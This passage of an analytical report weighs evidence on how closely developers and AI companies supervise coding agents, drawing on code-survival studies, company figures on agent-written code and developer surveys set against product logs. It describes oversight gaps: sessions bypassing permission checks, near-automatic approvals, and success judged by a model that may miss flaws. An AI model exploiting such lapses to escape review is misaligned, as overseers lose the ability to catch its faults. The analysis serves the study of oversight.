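Another way to judge review is to see how soon people have to change the merged code. Popescu and colleagues collected 111,969 pull requests by five agents and by people. From the merged ones, they took 1,560 commits by each agent and 1,560 by people, and checked what had happened to the code after three days, one week and three weeks.

Nearly half of the human commits still had all of their added lines after three days. The share was lower for every agent at all three times, but the differences were small. Popescu and colleagues compared every human commit with every agent commit using Cliff's delta, which is the share of pairs in which the agent's lines lasted better minus the share in which the human's did. The results ranged from −0.05 to −0.14, so human commits came out ahead 5 to 14 percentage points more often than ag

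commits did.

Some of that gap may come from the size of the changes. The median Claude Code pull request had 376 changed lines, compared with about 60 for people. A larger change has more places where somebody might edit it, even if each line is just as good. If every line independently had a 1% chance of changing, a 60-line change would survive intact 55% of the time (0.99^60), but a 376-line change only 2% of the time. Real lines don't change independently, so the actual effect must be much weaker. Size also can't be the whole explanation, because Codex's changes were about as small as people's and its code still survived less often.

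Agents' code also had more churn, meaning that a larger part of the files they touched was later added to or rewritten. The difference was again mostly small, and churn isn't always repair. If a developer adds gift cards to a shop the day after an agent correctly fixes the discount code, both changes may affect the same file. Agents also work more often in new projects, where most code changes quickly.

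The choice of commits makes the results even harder to use as a test of supervision. Popescu and colleagues took the agent's first real commit in each pull request, before any review, to be confident that the agent had written it. If a reviewer then had the agent make the discount check ignore capitalization, the replaced line would count as code that did not survive. An agent whose work people review carefully can therefore score worse than one whose code they merge unread.

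This study and the company data also follow code for only a short time. The study by He and colleagues looked for bug fixes within 14 days of a merge, and Popescu and colleagues followed code for three weeks. If a customer first discovers two months later that save10 gives the discount again, both studies will have counted the faulty line as stable.

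## What AI companies and developers report about their own work

A company can follow its own code from the first request to the finished product, which outsiders on GitHub can't do. Some companies have published figures on how much of their programming they delegate to coding agents, but these mostly measure who wrote the code. Surveys on how developers use and supervise agents come closer to measuring supervision. In the most direct survey, most developers say they watch their agents closely, which is hard to reconcile with the product logs.

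### What the company figures count

In February 2026, Truell wrote that cloud agents created 35% of the pull requests that Cursor merged internally. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Libnanews' *Developers* reports that Uber, which uses agents but doesn't sell them, attributed more than 70% of its proposed code changes to agents in August 2026.

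| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, February 2026 | 35% | Merged pull requests that cloud agents created |
| Uber, August 2026 | Over 70% | Proposed changes attributed to agents, local or cloud |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production that Anthropic attributes to Claude |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
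| Anthropic, May 2026 | 76% | Success rate of Claude Code sessions on the most open-ended tasks |

Cursor's 35% covers only cloud agents and excludes work that agents do on developers' laptops, so Uber, at 70%, doesn't necessarily delegate twice as much. Both companies also count a one-line fix the same as a thousand-line feature. Libnanews points out that Uber's figure is neither a share of its code nor a share of the human work.

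Anthropic counts lines, which takes size into account. Its leaders earlier put Claude's share at 90% or more, but that estimate included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only production code and is probably too low, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's work. Some of the remaining lines also come from automatically generated files, not from people.

Even a very high share of code written by Claude doesn't measure how much less code people write. If an engineer merged 1 unit of code a day in 2024, the figure was 8 by the second quarter of 2026. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would be 1.6 units, or 60% more than the engineer's daily output in 2024. Anthropic's engineers are unlikely to be typing more than before, and one employee said they hadn't written any code for about five months. The rest therefore probably includes many generated files and a lot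 of work by Claude that wasn't traced to it. But even if Claude's share were 90%, the remainder would be 0.8 units, nearly as much as an engineer merged before agents existed.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true effect to be somewhat smaller than that.

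### Authorship, leadership and intervention

Authorship is who produced the lines. Leadership is who decided what to do and how, and intervention is how often a person stepped in while the agent worked. Reviewing the finished code is a further step, and people can do it for every change even if they write none of the code. Both of these invented teams could truthfully announce that agents write 100% of their code:

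| Out of 100 merged changes | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote every line | 100 | 100 |
| A person chose the approach | 90 | 20 |
| A person corrected the agent while it worked | 40 | 5 |
| A person read the code before the merge | 100 | 30 |

Truell describes developers at Cursor who seem closer to Team A. Agents write almost all of their code, and the developers spend their time breaking down problems, reviewing the agents' output and giving feedback. The company that He and colleagues studied had moved some way towards Team B, since AI wrote most of its pull requests and about a third had no human review.

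Anthropic describes a similar split, in which people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In April 2026 it gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, roughly whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. Anthropic says setting the direction was people's only meaningful role.

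Anthropic also tested whether its models could have led its researchers' Claude Code sessions better than the researchers did. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed a model only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It rated Mythos Preview's step better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

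Anthropic chose the moments behind the 64% figure because the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so the figure doesn't show that the model leads better than a researcher. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If those two rates held generally, the model would win more than half of all decisions only if over two thirds of the researchers' decisions were weak. People whose judgment is mostly sound would still have good reason to keep making the decisions themselves, though a second opinion from the model could help when they are stuck.

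Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less over the past year, even on the hardest tasks. This fits the decline in interventions that it measured in late 2025. Anthropic takes the decline as evidence that Claude's code works, but staff would also correct Claude less if they had stopped checking its code.

The success rate isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. It rose by 50 percentage points in six months to the 76% in the table, but a session counts as successful only if a Claude model judges that the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections. Suppose an engineer at the online shop stops testing discount codes and no longer notices that save10 works after SAVE10. She makes one fewer correction, so the session counts as a success unless the judging model spots the flaw. An independent measure, such as faults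 found in production per thousand lines merged, would be a better test.

Anthropic has also added an automated reviewer, a Claude model that reads proposed changes before they merge. The company ran it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer is a useful addition because human engineers had missed these bugs, but it would still have missed about two thirds of them.

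Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck, so people there evidently still review a good deal of code. The company doesn't report what share of changes a person reads, or how carefully. If engineers merge eight times as many lines and spend the same total time reviewing them, they spend an eighth as much time on each line.

### How closely developers say they supervise

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, put the question of supervision to developers most directly. In late April 2026 it surveyed 1,100 developers and other working professionals, and it published the results on May 27 in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). One question was whether they let agents complete tasks without their intervention. The chart in *Agents on a leash* pairs each answer with a description, paraphrased here:

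| Answer | Share | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 36% | Reviews all output before the agent changes or opens any file |
| Rarely | 24% | Reviews most of the work and stops the agent frequently |
| Sometimes | 19% | Lets the agent work alone on simple tasks, but often halts it on complex ones |
| Often | 15% | Lets the agent work alone on both, but monitors it closely and occasionally stops it |
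| Mostly | 6% | Lets the agent work on both for long periods without stepping in |

The first two answers add up to 60%, although Stack Overflow reports that 63% rarely or never let agents run on autopilot. It also reports that 60% of respondents block agents from making unapproved changes, which seems to refer to the same two answers. But people who answered "rarely" review most but not all of the agent's work, so some changes may get through without their approval.

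Taken at face value, the answers show that very few developers leave an agent entirely alone. Only 6% chose a description in which nobody steps in for long periods, since even those who answered "often" say they monitor closely. But the question covers supervision only while the agent works. A developer who lets an agent run for twelve minutes and then has a colleague review the result for forty minutes would have to choose "often" or "mostly", and would look less careful than one who glances at each step and merges the result unread.

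Stack Overflow's much larger annual survey (2026) asked developers about their trust in AI output, and 14,304 of its 30,903 respondents answered the question. Of those, 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, 12.3% don't trust it for most tasks, and only 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions at work. These answers describe when people are willing to rely on AI, not how often they check it. A developer may trust a fix because the tests would be easy to run, and then not run them.

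Stack Overflow says the share of respondents with some trust in AI output rose from 31% to over 87% in a year. The 87% includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks, so the two figures are comparable only if both surveys offered similar answer options. Changes to the survey also complicate other comparisons with 2025. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow reworded its question about AI use in 2026 and stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession.

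What developers delegate also depends on the risk. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well and 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Developers who know the code can check an agent's work more easily, so they may supervise the work they delegate in familiar areas better than the work they delegate elsewhere.

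### How much of their code developers say agents write

JetBrains, which makes programming tools including a coding agent, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* reports that 90% of the developers used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. The company set quotas by region and weighted the answers by employment status, programming language and familiarity with its products, so the sample is probably more balanced than Stack Overflow's.

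Stack Overflow's April figures are far lower, with 50% of respondents using agents at work at least weekly. The figure for full-stack developers was 51%, so the students and executives in the survey can't explain the gap. Part of it may come from what people count as an agent. Another 16% told Stack Overflow that they used AI tools that were not autonomous, and some of them might have counted the same tools as agents in the JetBrains survey.

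JetBrains also asked developers how much work they hand over to agents, which adoption rates don't measure. Mittelstand Cafe's *Coding-Agenten schreiben 2026 fast die Hälfte des Codes* (2026), a press release from a company that sells a code-checking tool, reports the results. On average, developers said that agents had written 47% of their code entirely in the previous month. They said they had written 38% with AI assistance and 27% without AI. These shares add up to 112%, so at least one is too high or they cover different groups of people.

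The 47% fits the rest of the data better than the total does. JetBrains sorts developers into three groups:

| Group | Share of developers | Average share of their code |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | About 31% | 84% generated by agents |
| AI-assisted | About 47% | About 40% generated by agents |
| Manual | About 23% | About 75% written by hand |

The first two groups contribute about 45 percentage points to the average, so the average reaches 47% if agents generate only about 9% of the manual group's code.

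This average counts every developer equally, however much code they write, whereas Anthropic's 80% is a share of all lines. If each developer in the agentic group produced four times as much code as each of the others, agents would have generated about 64% of all the code in the survey, though the average across developers would still be 47%. The gap between ordinary developers and AI companies may therefore be smaller than the difference between the published percentages.

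For its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic surveyed roughly 9,700 Claude users about their work and compared their answers with a sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematical jobs, so the results aren't specific to programmers. People with a higher share of automated sessions said that AI could do more of their work entirely on its own. Handing over whole tasks may have led them to this view, or they may have handed tasks over because they already held it.

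Respondents with at least 15 years of experience estimated the share of their tasks that AI could do at about 10 points lower than those in their first year of work did. This is compatible with Sarkar's finding that experienced developers accept more of the Cursor agent's code, because a senior engineer can accept most of an agent's code and still think that little of her job consists of writing code. Experienced respondents were also more likely to mention building trust and managing people as work that AI could never do.

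The survey also gives some evidence on whether people will stay able to supervise agents. Respondents who delegated most were about as likely as others to say they learn more when they use AI. Anthropic cautions that these are self-assessments and don't rule out a loss of skill. A developer who no longer writes code may feel she is learning a lot while getting worse at spotting flaws in it.

### Why surveys and logs disagree

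Most of Stack Overflow's respondents said they rarely or never let agents finish tasks alone. In Claude Code's logs, a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and users approve 97% of the requests they do see. Both could be accurate, because surveys count people and logs usually count sessions. Here is an invented group of 100 developers:

| How they work | Developers | Sessions each per week | Total sessions |
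|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise the agent closely | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Let the agent run | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |

A survey would find that 60% of these developers supervise closely. A log would show the agent running freely in 84% of sessions.

Some developers use agents much more than others. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 85% of people who worked with several specialised agents used agents daily, compared with 54% of those who worked with one. Hollick's figures for Cursor's heaviest users also suggest that usage is uneven. Anthropic's study of who makes the decisions also counted sessions, so someone who used Claude Code constantly could appear in it many times. The Economic Index survey limits this repetition by capping the number of sessions from each person.

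Developers may also describe the rule they try to follow rather than what they do when they are busy. In the April survey, the "never" answer describes someone who reviews all output before an agent even opens a file. About half of the respondents had used Claude Code in the previous six months, and Claude Code doesn't ask permission to read files, so any of those users who chose "never" can't have worked exactly that way in Claude Code. They probably chose the answer closest to their general attitude. Similarly, many of the testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment might sincerely have said that they review what the agent does.

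"Review" can mean several things. In the April survey it meant checking output before the agent acts. At Cursor it can mean watching a video of the finished feature, and at Anthropic an AI model does part of it. On GitHub, an approval without a comment counts. A company could therefore report that all of its code is reviewed when an automated reviewer reads every change and a person approves each one without reading it. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* describes checking as the new bottleneck in programming, based on more than 1,100 responses. Sonar sells tools that check code, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

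Survey respondents differ from the developers whose usage is logged. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and 64% of respondents to its annual survey said they now visit the site less for simple questions. Developers who hand most of their work to agents may rarely visit at all, so the survey could miss many of the people who supervise least. Stack Overflow's April respondents also used GitHub Copilot more than Claude Code, while most of the detailed telemetry comes from Claude Code.

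Stack Overflow's annual survey closed on August 5, 2026, and JetBrains had finished collecting answers by the end of July. Both surveys therefore ended before Anthropic made auto mode the default on August 14. Some developers who told Stack Overflow in April that they reviewed each step may have been reviewing only because their tool stopped and asked them. Repeating the April question could show whether they still review each step.

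Anthropic could already test how reliable these self-reports are by putting Stack Overflow's question to the people in its Economic Index survey and comparing each person's answer with the permission settings, interruptions and rejected plans in their Claude Code sessions. If the people who answer "never" mostly run in auto mode, the surveys overstate how much developers supervise agents while they work. If they mostly work in Manual mode but account for few of the sessions, the surveys and the logs are both accurate, and they differ because the surveys count people and the logs count sessions.
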